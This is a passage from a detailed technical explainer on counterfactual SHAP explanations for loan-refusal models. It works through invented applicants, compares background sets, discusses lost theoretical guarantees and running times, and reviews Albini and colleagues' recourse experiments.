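The nearest accepted people may have scores well below the threshold, in which case the attributions explain a bigger improvement than the applicant needs. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Albini and colleagues therefore also try projecting these neighbours onto the decision boundary, which separates the cases the model accepts from those it refuses.

A projection finds a point where the model's decision changes on the straight line between the applicant and Hugo, who earns £40,000 and has no missed payments. There must be such a point because the model refuses the applicant and accepts Hugo. The search repeatedly halves the line, starting at the midpoint, which has an income of £34,000 and 1.5 missed payments. If the model accepts the midpoint, the search continues in the half nearer the applicant. If the model refuses it, the search continues in the half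 nearer Hugo. Ten halvings locate a change of decision to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

Hugo scores 0.3, so the attributions against Hugo add up to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The attributions against a projected point that scores just under the threshold of 0.5 add up to about 0.4, which is how far the applicant's score must fall for acceptance. With decision trees, the total may be well above that distance, because the score may jump from above 0.5 to well below it.

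Projection can make points less plausible than real cases because it can produce impossible values, such as 1.5 missed payments. Features like occupation have no halfway values. The line may also cross the boundary more than once, and halving finds only one crossing, which may not be the nearest.

NICE, the algorithm of Brughmans and colleagues, also produces a point between the applicant and the neighbour, but it changes a few features completely instead of changing all of them partway. It starts from the applicant and copies one value at a time from the nearest unlike neighbour. In the version that aims for the fewest changes, it always copies the value that improves the score most, and it stops when the decision changes. With Hugo as the neighbour, copying his income would lower the applicant's score to 0.7 and copying his missed payments would lower it to 0.4, so NICE would copy the missed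 payments and stop.

The result is a person who earns £28,000 and has missed no payments. If SHAP used this person as its reference point, income would get an attribution of exactly zero, because the applicant earns the same amount. That is a clear answer for someone who wants the shortest list of changes, but it hides the effect of the applicant's income on the score.

### TrustyAI's generated backgrounds

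The TrustyAI toolkit had a feature called "counterfactual background generation" in 2021, the year in which the first version of the CF-SHAP paper appeared. The two methods have similar names and can give very different explanations. Geada and colleagues start from a reference output, such as the lowest house price in the data, and proceed as follows:

1. Choose as seeds the *s* training cases whose outputs are closest to the reference output.
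2. Change a seed's values slightly, at random, and search from there for a point whose output is approximately the reference output.
3. Repeat this *n* times for each seed, with new random changes each time so that the points vary.
4. Use all *s* × *n* points as the background set.

The search in step 2 has hard and soft constraints. Every solution must match the reference output and leave features marked as unchangeable at their original values. The soft constraints favour points that are close to the starting point and differ from it in few features, and breaking them only makes a solution less attractive. The toolkit's solver tries variations on the best candidate so far and keeps a list of recent moves to avoid returning to the same candidates.

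The search starts from the seeds, so the hard constraint on unchangeable features keeps a point's age equal to the seed's age, not the applicant's. The method does let the user control the total that SHAP divides up, because the average score of the background set will be close to a number the user chose.

For a classifier, Geada and colleagues suggest a reference output at which all classes are equally likely. With a threshold of 0.5, this would put the points near the decision boundary, as projection does, but possibly far from the applicant. If the same search started from the applicant instead of the seeds, with a target score just on the accepted side, it would produce a form of CF-SHAP with artificial neighbours. This version could keep the applicant's age and other fixed features unchanged, which the plain neighbour search does not do.

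### Which way to change a feature

Compared with Hugo, the applicant has an attribution of 0.15 for income and 0.45 for missed payments. Both are positive, even though the income is too low and the number of missed payments too high, because a positive attribution means only that the applicant's value raises the risk score compared with the reference points.

The direction of change is common sense for income and missed payments, but less clear for the number of open accounts, where both very few and very many might look risky. If a model is monotonic in a feature, meaning that raising the feature either never lowers the score or never raises it, the direction follows from the model. Barocas and colleagues count monotonicity among the assumptions that people make too easily, and an ordinary tree-based model may not be monotonic.

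Albini and colleagues get the direction from the neighbours. For each feature, the derived trend is the sign of the difference between the neighbours' average value and the applicant's value:

$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sign}\!\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{x' \in B} x'_i \;-\; x_i \right)$$

A trend of +1 means the accepted neighbours have a higher average value for the feature than the applicant does, and −1 means they have a lower one. CF-SHAP reports the trend next to the attribution, so an applicant might learn that missed payments matter most and that the number should go down, but not by how much.

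With Eve and Femi as the neighbours, the average number of missed payments is 0.5, against the applicant's three, so the trend is −1, as it should be. Their average income is £26,500, below the applicant's £28,000, so the trend for income is also −1. This would be bad advice, because a lower income worsens the score in this model. Eve and Femi got their loans because they missed fewer payments, despite their lower average income.

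The sign of the attribution partly protects against this mistake. A negative attribution means the applicant's value is already better for the score than the neighbours' values, so moving towards the neighbours would usually make the score worse. The trend is useful as advice only when the attribution is positive, and even then it can fail.

Suppose an applicant has a value of 5 on some feature and the four nearest accepted cases have values of 2, 3, 9 and 10. Their average is 6, so the trend is +1 and the advice is to increase the feature. But the closest accepted value is 3, which is two units below the applicant's, while the closest one above is four units away. Following the trend to the average would also bring the applicant to 6, a value none of the neighbours has. If the last two values were 7 and 8 instead, the average would be 5 and the trend would be zero, as if the feature needed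 no change.

This problem can arise in an ordinary model, for example when low and high values are both safe and middle values are risky. It can also arise in a monotonic model, if the people at 9 and 10 got their loans because of other features rather than this one. Because the trend is computed one feature at a time, it can't be used to tell these situations apart.

A single extreme neighbour can also determine the trend. If 99 neighbours earn £27,000 and the hundredth earns £200,000, the average is £28,730. The trend for an applicant on £28,000 is then upward, although 99 of the 100 accepted neighbours earn less. Averaging the quantiles instead of the raw values would largely prevent this, but it would not help when the neighbours are split, as in the example with 2, 3, 9 and 10.

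Projection could help there, though not reliably. If it moved the neighbours at 9 and 10 back to 6 and 7 and left the other two where they were, the average would drop to 4.5 and the trend would become −1. With other numbers, it could turn a correct trend into a wrong one.

A simpler precaution is to count how many neighbours lie above the applicant and how many below. A 95 to 5 split supports a clear direction, while a 50 to 50 split means there isn't one. Wachter and colleagues would probably find an even split useful, since they favour showing people several different ways to get another outcome. A single average hides those alternatives, and the more the neighbours vary, the less well it describes any of them.

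## How the new reference points redistribute the attributions

Once the search has found an applicant's neighbours, CF-SHAP applies the ordinary Shapley formula. Only the function *v* changes. Write *B(x, f)* for the *K* counterfactual points of applicant *x* under model *f*. The score with only the features in *S* present is then

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{x' \in B(x,\, f)} f\big(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}\big)$$

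The CF-SHAP values are the Shapley values of this *v*. Albini and colleagues define the full CF-SHAP explanation as these values plus the derived trends. Their definition allows any distribution of counterfactual points, so a lender could give closer neighbours more weight, but they tested the plain average.

*B(x, f)* depends on both *x* and *f* because different applicants have different neighbours, and the same applicant can have different neighbours under different models.

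### A linear score

Suppose a model uses two features, the debt ratio (debt payments as a percentage of income) and the years of credit history:

$$f = 0.1 \times \text{debt ratio} - 0.5 \times \text{years of history} - 1$$

The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0. An applicant with a debt ratio of 40 and five years of history scores 4 − 2.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the bank refuses the loan.

In a linear model, swapping one value changes the score by the same amount whatever the other values are, so the order in which features join makes no difference. Kumar and colleagues derive the resulting formula:

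$$\phi_i = \beta_i \,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Here *β*ᵢ is the feature's coefficient and *x̄*ᵢ is its average in the background set. The feature's attribution depends on the reference people only through this average. Three invented background sets give the following attributions.

| Background set | Average debt ratio | Average history | Average score | Debt attribution | History attribution | Total |
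|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 50 | 9 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| All accepted | 45 | 12 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +3.5 | 3.0 |
| Nearest accepted | 34 | 6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 | 1.1 |

The model is the same in every row, and a point of debt always adds 0.1 to the score. Only the gap between the applicant and the reference people changes. The average person in the training set carries more debt than the applicant, and so does the average accepted person, who makes up for it with a long credit history. Compared with either average, the applicant's debt counts in their favour. The nearest accepted people have less debt than the applicant, so the debt attribution changes sign.

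The totals change because each one equals 0.5 minus the average score in that row. The applicant's score has to fall by only 0.5 to get the loan, but the comparison with all accepted people explains a gap six times as large, mostly because those people have seven more years of history. The applicant needs only one more year, since 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. Cutting the debt ratio to 35 would also be enough, but neither of the first two explanations would give the applicant a reason to try it.

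CF-SHAP ranks debt slightly above history here, at 0.6 against 0.5, because the neighbours' debt ratio is six points lower on average and their history one year longer. This ranking doesn't show that debt is easier to change. If the neighbours had averaged a debt ratio of 37 and seven years of history, the attributions would have been 0.3 for debt and 1.0 for history, and history would have ranked first.

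### A small decision tree

The averages are no longer enough when features interact. Suppose a tree gives a score of 1, which means refusal, to anyone with a debt ratio above 35 *and* less than six years of history, and 0 to everyone else. The same applicant, with a debt ratio of 40 and five years of history, scores 1.

The next table compares the applicant with each of four people. The two middle columns show the score after replacing one of the person's values with the applicant's. Replacing both values always gives a score of 1.

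| Reference person (debt, history) | Own score | With the applicant's debt | With the applicant's history | Debt attribution | History attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 5), accepted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (30, 8), accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (50, 12), accepted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (45, 4), refused | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first person has the same history as the applicant, so debt accounts for the whole difference. In the second comparison, neither of the applicant's values raises the score alone. Whichever is added second raises it from 0 to 1, and each is added second in half of the orders, so each feature is attributed 0.5. The third person already has a high debt ratio, so the applicant's debt adds nothing and history accounts for the whole difference. The fourth person scores the same as the applicant, and so does every mixture of the two, so both features are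 attributed zero.

The first two people are the nearest accepted ones. With *K* = 2, CF-SHAP averages their rows and gives debt ¾ and history ¼. Averaging all four rows gives each feature ⅜, for a total of ¾. The refused person adds nothing to either feature but still counts in the average, which lowers it. If 85% of the reference people were refused, as in Merrick and Taly's lending example, the total would be 0.15.

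Debt's attribution of ¾ is three times that of history because the two neighbours differ from the applicant mainly in debt. This is the case even though, in this model, the applicant can get the loan by changing either feature alone, with a debt ratio of 35 or a sixth year of history. An applicant with the same two values but different neighbours could get the opposite ranking from the same tree.

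### Properties that need a fixed background set

SHAP's formal guarantees hold for any background set, and Albini and colleagues conclude that CF-SHAP inherits them. Local accuracy does hold for each applicant, as the totals in both examples show.

A feature gets an attribution of zero if the applicant and all the reference people have the same value for it, because swapping equal values never changes the score. This makes sense for explaining how the applicant differs from people who got the loan, but it can hide the model's reliance on a feature from an auditor. If a 23-year-old's accepted neighbours were all 23 too, age would get an attribution of zero even in a model that penalises young people heavily.

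The changing neighbours cause problems for guarantees that compare two models. Shapley values are additive across games, so for a fixed background set, the SHAP values of two models add up to those of their sum. Albini and colleagues explain that this additivity fails for CF-SHAP because a counterfactual point for one model may not be one for another.

Splitting the linear score above into two models shows how:

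$$f_1 = 0.1 \times \text{debt ratio} - 3.7 \qquad f_2 = 2.7 - 0.5 \times \text{years of history}$$

The applicant scores 0.3 on the first model and 0.2 on the second, and either score alone would lead to refusal. Suppose the data contain three other people and *K* = 1.

| Person (debt, history) | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | *f*₁ + *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (36, 5) | −0.1, accepted | 0.2, refused | 0.1, refused |
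| Jack (41, 6) | 0.4, refused | −0.3, accepted | 0.1, refused |
| Kim (34, 6) | −0.3, accepted | −0.3, accepted | −0.6, accepted |

Under the first model, the nearest accepted person is Ines, and relative to her, the applicant's debt has an attribution of 0.4. Under the second, the nearest is Jack, and relative to him, the applicant's history has an attribution of 0.5. The combined model accepts only Kim, and relative to her, the applicant's debt has an attribution of 0.6 and their history 0.5. The debt attributions differ because they come from comparisons with different people. If Kim were the reference point for all three models, the attributions from the first two would sum to those from the combined model.

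This loss matters less than it may seem. Albini and colleagues call it a necessary consequence of tailoring the comparison, and note that SHAP has the same problem when it uses all differently predicted cases as reference points, since that set also depends on the model. Kumar and colleagues doubted that adding games meant much for explanations. Fast algorithms for tree ensembles rely on additivity, but only after the reference points are fixed. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that, for one case and one reference point, the Shapley values of a forest are the average of those of its trees. CF-SHAP finds the neighbours using the whole ensemble, then keeps them fixed while the algorithm goes through the trees. However, a bank that adds two scorecards together can't produce a CF-SHAP explanation for the combined scorecard by adding the two existing explanations.

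The guarantee that Lundberg and Lee call consistency needs the same caution, although the 2022 paper lists it among the inherited properties without this caveat. Roughly, if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, whatever other features are present, its attribution should not fall. Suppose the bank replaces the original linear score with one that reacts more strongly to debt:

$$f = 0.15 \times \text{debt ratio} - 0.5 \times \text{years of history} - 3.2$$

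The applicant scores 0.3 and the bank still refuses the loan. But someone with a debt ratio of 37 and five years of history, whom the old model refused with a score of 0.2, now scores −0.15 and is accepted. If this person replaces Kim as the nearest accepted case, the debt attribution drops from 0.6 to 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, even though the model now gives debt more weight. With Kim as the reference point, it would have risen to 0.9. Consistency holds for the Shapley formula, but someone comparing CF-SHAP reports from before and after a model update can't rely on it.

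Comparing applicants also becomes harder. With a fixed background set, two people with equal scores have attributions that add up to the same total. Under CF-SHAP, two people who both score 0.5 may have totals of 1.1 and 0.6 if their neighbours' scores average −0.6 and −0.1 respectively. Analysts often rank features for a whole model by averaging the sizes of SHAP values over many cases, but applicants with distant neighbours would dominate an average of CF-SHAP values. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, whose neighbourhood method has a similar problem, suggest dividing each attribution by the sum of the absolute values. This turns attributions of 0.6 and 0.5 into shares of 55% and 45%, but it gives up local accuracy.

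### How far the reference scores are from the threshold

Albini and colleagues expect the average score of the counterfactual points to lie near the threshold, so that the attributions add up to roughly the improvement the applicant needs. The match would be exact if the model were continuous and the points lay exactly on the decision boundary. Their appendix reports the measured absolute difference between the average background score and the threshold.

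| Background set | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest cases with the opposite decision | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| The same cases projected onto the boundary | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All cases with the opposite label | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| All cases with the opposite decision | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Whole training set | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The figures must be in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a bad and a good outcome, because the HELOC threshold is a probability of 0.40 and no probability can differ from that by 0.94. The average score of the HELOC neighbours corresponds to a risk of about 28%, and the average for all accepted cases to about 21%. A refused HELOC applicant who needs to get down to 40% is therefore still compared with people well below that. Choosing the nearest accepted cases removes between a quarter and three-fifths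 of the excess, depending on the dataset, and projection removes most of the rest. A small excess remains because a tree model's score jumps at the boundary.

In all three datasets, the average score of the whole training set is closer to the threshold than that of the nearest neighbours. The training set contains both accepted and refused cases, whose scores lie on opposite sides of the threshold and partly cancel out, so its average can be close to the threshold even if hardly anyone's score is. In the small tree above, the four reference people average ¼, which is closer to a threshold of 0.5 than the two neighbours' average of 0, even though one of the four is uninformative for the applicant. This measure is therefore informative for sets in which everyone received the opposite decision, but can mislead for others.

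### Scoring people who do not exist

The nearest neighbours are real people, but SHAP also uses the model's scores for points that combine each neighbour's feature values with the applicant's. HELOC has 23 features, so an applicant and a neighbour who differ on all of them produce 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million, and only two of these are known to describe real people.

Kumar and colleagues object that the model never learned how to score such cases, so explanations depend on how it happens to extrapolate. For example, the applicant's debt got an attribution of 0 against the person with a debt ratio of 50 and 12 years of history because the small tree gives the mixture (50, 5) a score of 1. Suppose nobody in the data combines so much debt with such a short history. Another model could then give every real person the same score as the tree but give (50, 5) a score of 0. The attributions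 would change from 0 for debt and 1 for history to ½ for each.

A dishonest lender could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others in which a model discriminates on a protected feature in real cases but behaves differently on the artificial cases SHAP creates, so the explanations look fair. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) adds that explanations based on unrealistic cases are often incorrect and can hide a model's reliance on sensitive features even when no one intends it.

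CF-SHAP at least avoids the worst form of mixing, because it takes all of the missing values from the same neighbour, so they fit together. Another version of SHAP draws each missing value independently, perhaps an income from one person and a mortgage from another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this makes the problem worse, but also reports that the analysts in its study rated that version the clearest. The clarity ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether the underlying cases are realistic.

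Closer reference points should help further by keeping the mixtures nearer to real data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie on a ring. If the ring has radius 1, an applicant is at (1, 0) and the reference point is a quarter of the way round, at (0, 1), then the two mixtures are (1, 1), well outside the ring, and (0, 0), at its empty centre. If the reference point is only ten degrees away, at about (0.98, 0.17), the mixtures are (1, 0.17) and (0.98, 0), both within 2% of the ring. Attacks like the one above also become harder, because they rely on telling mixtures from real people, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' classifiers struggled to do that when the reference points were nearby.

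Ghalebikesabi and colleagues add the conditions that the neighbourhood is small and the data form a fairly coherent shape. CF-SHAP can't guarantee a small neighbourhood for applicants with no accepted people nearby. Strongly refused applicants will therefore often have the least realistic mixtures, though they may most need a trustworthy explanation.

Using a nearby reference point also does little to stop SHAP from breaking strict rules between features. Suppose an applicant has no mortgage and a mortgage balance of zero, and a neighbour has one mortgage with £500 left to pay. The two are nearly identical financially, but SHAP can still combine their features into an impossible person with no mortgage and a £500 balance. A lender could treat such features as a single player that SHAP swaps together, but the explanation would be less detailed.

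It helps most when the neighbour and the applicant share exact values, because fewer differing features produce fewer mixtures of the two. If only one feature differs, there are no mixtures, and if two differ, there are two. This is a reason to use reference points that change few features, such as those NICE builds, although each of those is itself partly artificial.

The objection still stands. CF-SHAP probably reduces the problem on typical cases, but the evidence for that comes from Neighbourhood SHAP rather than from a test of CF-SHAP itself. A lender could easily run such a test by sampling mixtures and measuring how far each lies from its nearest real case.

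### The algorithm and its running time

CF-SHAP finds the counterfactual points, computes SHAP values against them and takes the derived trends from the same points. Computing the SHAP values looks hopeless with 8.4 million mixtures for each neighbour, but a tree allows a shortcut. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, set it out leaf by leaf. A leaf is an end point of the tree, where the model gives its output, and one path of yes/no splits leads to it. At each split there are four possibilities:

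- Only the applicant's value leads towards the leaf. The mixture can reach the leaf only if it takes this feature from the applicant.
- Only the neighbour's value does. The mixture must then take this feature from the neighbour.
- Both values do, and the feature makes no difference at this split.
- Neither does, and no mixture reaches the leaf.

Suppose a leaf has output *w*, and reaching it requires *p* features from the applicant and *q* from the neighbour. The leaf then contributes the following to the Shapley values:

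$$\frac{w}{p\binom{p+q}{p}} \ \text{ for each of the } p \text{ features}, \qquad \frac{-w}{q\binom{p+q}{q}} \ \text{ for each of the } q \text{ features}$$

Adding these amounts over all leaves and trees gives the exact attributions. In the small tree, only the leaf for high debt and a short history has a non-zero output. The neighbour at (30, 8) fails both splits on the path to that leaf, so both features must come from the applicant. With *w* = 1, *p* = 2 and *q* = 0, each feature gets ½, as in the table. The neighbour at (30, 5) fails only the debt split, so *p* = 1 and debt gets the full attribution of 1.

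The algorithm repeats this for every neighbour, so its running time grows in proportion to *K*, as does the time needed to average the neighbours for the trends. A plain neighbour search should take roughly the same time for any *K*, because it has to measure the distance to every candidate whether it keeps 10 or 100 of them. Albini and colleagues, however, say that the search time also grows in proportion to *K*.

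Each time is the fastest of ten runs, in microseconds (millionths of a second) per explanation. Each run applied the method to the samples in a dataset for more than a tenth of a second, and the total time was divided by the number of explanations produced.

| Method | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-SHAP, 100 neighbours | 646 | 2,646 | 620 |
| CF-SHAP, 10 neighbours | 189 | 419 | 165 |
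| SHAP, 100 cases with the opposite label | 619 | 3,024 | 652 |
| SHAP, 100 cases with the opposite decision | 597 | 3,015 | 640 |
| SHAP, 100 training cases | 380 | 2,209 | 408 |

If the time rises linearly with the number of neighbours, each extra neighbour adds about 5 microseconds on HELOC and wine and 25 on Lending Club, to a fixed time of 110 to 170 microseconds. Even on the slowest dataset, a lender could explain 100,000 refusals in under five minutes, using 100 neighbours for each.

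CF-SHAP takes about as long to run as the method that uses cases with the opposite decision as reference points, which Albini and colleagues treat as the strongest competing method. It is 8% slower on HELOC, 12% faster on Lending Club and 3% faster on wine. Compared with the method that uses ordinary training cases, it is 70%, 20% and 52% slower on the same three datasets, so the paper's conclusion that CF-SHAP takes about as long as competing methods does not hold for that comparison.

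A method with an additional search can still be faster, probably because an applicant and a close neighbour follow the same branches at most splits, which leaves fewer combinations for the algorithm to process. This would also explain why ordinary training cases are the quickest, since many of them were refused and resemble a refused applicant. The differences are too small to matter to a lender.

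### Faster algorithms since 2022

SHAP for trees has become much faster since these tests, but most of the speedup applies to fixed background sets. The shap library processes every pair of an explained case and a reference point separately. Nadel and Wettenstein's method, WOODELF, counts how many reference points follow each pattern of branches, then looks up the answer for each explained case. They used it to explain about 3 million network connections against a background of 4.9 million. By their estimate, the shap library would take eight years to do this. An algorithm from 2023 took 44 minutes, and WOODELF takes 162 seconds on an ordinary processor.

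The counting step slows down sharply for deep trees. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) makes it faster. With trees 12 levels deep and a fraud dataset of 118,108 cases to explain against 472,432 reference points, the new version takes 104 seconds, the original takes 58 minutes, and the shap library would take an estimated 97 days.

CF-SHAP benefits little from this because every applicant has a new background set, so the counts must be recomputed each time. Nadel and Wettenstein note that the shap library may be faster on small datasets, and one applicant with 100 neighbours is a very small dataset. A lender could save some work by recording once which branches each training case follows, but CF-SHAP is already fast enough that few would do this.

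These algorithms matter more for the methods CF-SHAP is compared with than for CF-SHAP itself. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) reports that the interventional method became slow with even moderately large background sets, and that the documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 reference points. Users could therefore only roughly estimate the comparison with the whole population. They can now compute it exactly, as well as the comparison with all accepted applicants. CF-SHAP never had this sampling problem, because its 100 neighbours are the intended comparison rather than a sample of a larger set. A new test could therefore compare CF-SHAP with methods that use complete background sets, instead of limiting those methods to 100 random cases.

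Another recent speed-up, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), does not apply here. It is up to ten times faster than the standard method on an ordinary processor and has been merged into XGBoost, but it computes path-dependent SHAP, the version that the shap library uses when there is no background set, so it cannot use the neighbours as a background set. It cannot serve as an approximation either, because credit data contain many correlated features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the path-dependent and interventional versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated, even when both are based on the same population.

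### Software

The method's inventors published a Python package, *cf-shap*, in 2022 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The package's documentation, *Counterfactual SHAP* (J.P. Morgan AI Research, 2022), describes a modular framework that includes the explanation methods and the measures used to evaluate them. A separate repository holds the code for the paper's experiments. The package requires shap 0.39.0 or later, and its developers tested it with Python 3.6 and 3.8, which are now old. Results obtained with a current version of shap are worth checking, especially because the library's defaults have changed since then.

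Local accuracy provides a quick check that each applicant's attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the neighbours' average score, in the same units. If they don't, the code may have mixed up log-odds and probabilities, or the library may have dropped some of the neighbours. The sum comes out right for any background set, so the check can't detect neighbours chosen from the wrong class. It's worth also running the model on the neighbours to confirm that it accepts them.

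## Tests of whether the explanations point to cheaper changes

The Shapley formula guarantees that CF-SHAP's attributions add up, but not that acting on them takes an applicant less effort than acting on ordinary SHAP values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. It proves that for a broad class of methods, users who rely on attributions to find recourse cannot in general do better than random guessing. A method is in this class if its attributions add up to a meaningful total for each case and its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of those for each model. CF-SHAP fails the second condition because its neighbours depend on the model, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But in the proof, the problem comes from the adding-up requirement and the use of reference points, and CF-SHAP has both.

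"In general" here covers every possible model, including very strange ones. Lenders use only a narrow range of models, and only experiments can show whether an explanation helps with those. To test this, Albini and colleagues devised a measure called counterfactual-ability, the cost to a simulated user of reversing the decision by following an explanation.

### The simulated user

The simulated user receives an attribution and a direction for each feature, and proceeds as follows:

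1. Discard every feature with a zero or negative attribution, and keep the *k* largest of the rest.
2. Move each of these features in its given direction, and leave all other features alone.
3. Continue along a straight line, measured in quantiles, until the model's decision changes.
4. Record the distance covered as the cost.

Let *w*ᵢ be the share of the effort that goes to feature *i*, with the shares adding up to 1, and let *τ*ᵢ be its direction, +1 for up and −1 for down. After a total effort of *s*, the feature stands at

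$$Q_i(x'_i) = Q_i(x_i) + s\, w_i\, \tau_i$$

The cost depends on the smallest *s* at which the model accepts the applicant. Quantiles must lie between 0 and 1, so the line may end before reaching a point the model accepts.

The 2022 paper prints a minus sign where this formula has a plus. It defines the derived trend as positive when the accepted neighbours have higher values than the applicant, so subtracting the trend would move the applicant away from them. Someone refused for missing three payments, for example, would have to miss more. The intended movement must be towards the neighbours' average, and anyone who reimplements the test should check the sign first.

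The invented applicant from the earlier sections earns £28,000 (quantile 0.35) and has missed three payments (quantile 0.95). Against Hugo, who earns £40,000 and has missed none, missed payments have an attribution of 0.45 and income 0.15. Suppose the model accepts this applicant with one missed payment (quantile 0.80) but not with two, and a modest rise in income does not change this. With *k* = 1, the user changes only missed payments, which takes a quantile shift of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Under an explanation that put income first, the user would change only income. If the decision changed only at an income of £70,000, say at quantile 0.92, that would take a shift of 0.57, so the first explanation would lead to a much smaller change.

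With *k* above 1, the user must decide how to divide the effort among the features. Albini and colleagues tried two rules. Under proportional effort, each feature's share matches its share of the attributions, so here missed payments get three times as much effort as income. Under random effort, the shares are random, so the sizes of the attributions affect only which features are selected, and an explanation can help only by picking the right features and directions.

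They also measured distance in two ways. The L1 norm adds up the quantile changes. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example, the distances are as follows.

| Simulated user | Change in missed payments | Change in income | Cost, L1 | Cost, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| *k* = 2, proportional effort | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
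| *k* = 2, effort split evenly | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

When a user spreads the effort over several features, the L2 norm gives a lower cost than the other norm. In this example, spreading the effort has no advantage under either norm, because the extra income achieves nothing. With *k* = 1, all the effort goes to one feature, so both norms and both effort rules give the same cost. Results for one feature are therefore the easiest to interpret, because they don't depend on how the simulated user divides the effort.

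### Three datasets and three rivals

Albini and colleagues trained XGBoost models on two credit datasets, HELOC and Lending Club, and on Wine Quality, where the model judges wines from their chemical measurements. They explained up to 4,000 cases that the model rejected from each test set. This limit could have affected only Lending Club, because the HELOC test set has 2,962 applications and the wine test set has 1,470 wines.

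The main tests compared CF-SHAP, using 100 neighbours, with SHAP using each of three fixed background sets: training cases of every kind, cases with the opposite label, and cases with the opposite decision. The last is the strongest baseline. Apart from a complication involving directions, any gain over it should come from choosing *nearby* accepted people.

For each rejected case, the explanation with the lower cost wins. The score is the percentage of cases that CF-SHAP wins minus the percentage it loses, so a positive number favours CF-SHAP. An appendix breaks the scores down by the number of neighbours and the number of features changed. Against cases with the opposite decision, with *K* = 100, they are:

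| Features changed | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| *k* = 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

For a user who changes up to five features, CF-SHAP points to the cheaper change more often on every dataset. The margins are moderate. If there were no ties, a score of +17.1 would mean winning about 59% of cases and losing 41%, and a score of +6.4 would mean winning about 53% and losing 47%.

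When a user changes only one feature, CF-SHAP loses on both lending datasets and wins only on the wine dataset, which has no applicants. Albini and colleagues' claim that it beats the baselines on all three datasets is right for five features but too strong as a general statement. The one-feature case matters in practice because a refused borrower may well start with the feature at the top of the list.

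Some of these differences could be due to chance. With *n* cases, the standard error of wins minus losses is at most 100/√*n* percentage points. Perhaps 1,500 of the HELOC test applications were refused, which would make the standard error at most about 2.6 points, so −1.0 is effectively a draw. If Lending Club supplied the full 4,000 cases, its standard error is at most 1.6 points, and both the loss of 7.8 and the gain of 17.1 are too large to attribute to the choice of cases. With 500 rejected wines, the standard error would be at most 4.5 points, and the wine results would be encouraging but not conclusive.

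If two explanations put the same feature first and agree on its direction, the costs are identical and the comparison is a tie. A score near zero in the first row could therefore mean that the methods usually agree about the top feature, or that they often disagree and win about equally often. A table of wins, losses and ties would distinguish the two.

### How a better comparison can give a worse first choice

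The linear score from the previous section may explain why CF-SHAP loses with one feature even though it compares the applicant with more relevant people. In that example, either five points less debt or one more year of history is enough to get the loan.

CF-SHAP gave debt an attribution of 0.6 and history 0.5, so the simulated user cuts debt. SHAP against all accepted applicants gave history 3.5 and debt −0.5, so that user waits for a longer history. Suppose that cutting debt by five points is a shift of 0.12 in quantiles and adding a year of history is a shift of 0.06. The second user's change is then half the size of the first's, so CF-SHAP does worse in this case.

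The attributions depend on the gap between the applicant and the reference people, but the smallest single change, measured in quantiles, depends only on how fast the score falls per quantile step. With other quantiles, the same ranking would have performed best. So comparing the applicant with nearby people does not guarantee a good first choice, even in a model with no interactions.

Such a mistake matters less when more features are changed, because the feature that would have needed the smallest change is probably somewhere in the top five. Changing more features also suits CF-SHAP in particular, because its reference people differ from the applicant in several modest ways at once. An applicant who makes several of those changes together moves towards people whom the model accepts, while making only one produces a mixture of the applicant's values and theirs, which the model may reject.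 This would explain the swing of almost 25 points on Lending Club between one feature and five, though Albini and colleagues did not test the explanation.

Another possible explanation is that some of the derived trends have the wrong direction. If the user changes only one feature and its trend is wrong, the decision may never reverse, but when the user changes five features, the other four can make up for the error.

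### How many neighbours to use

The results also depend on *K*. With a single neighbour, CF-SHAP's advantage over SHAP computed against cases with the opposite decision largely disappears. When the comparison is with one person, every accidental difference from that person counts as a reason for the refusal. Any feature on which the two agree gets an attribution of zero, so the simulated user never changes it, even if it would be easy to change. Averaging over more people reduces the effect of these coincidences.

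This counts against the idea that the closest counterfactual makes the best reference point. The nearest accepted case, the one most like the applicant, is a poor guide when used alone.

On Wine Quality, the advantage also collapses at *K* = 1,000. The training set has 3,428 wines, so 1,000 neighbours are about 29% of it, and a larger share of the wines with the opposite decision. CF-SHAP is then comparing each wine with largely the same wines as the competing method does, so there is little reason to expect different attributions. A *K* of 1,000 is less extreme for Lending Club, where the search covered up to 10,000 loans.

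So the useful range of *K* lies somewhere between one neighbour and a large part of the dataset, and its upper end depends on how much data there is. Albini and colleagues took the figure of 100 from the shap library's limit on background sets, which has no connection with recourse. This makes it less likely that they picked the number because it gave the best results, but a lender still has no reason to think that 100 is right for its own data. The lender could find out by running the simulation on past refusals with several values of *K*, which needs only the model and the applications, not repayment records.

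### Whether the changed applicant resembles anyone

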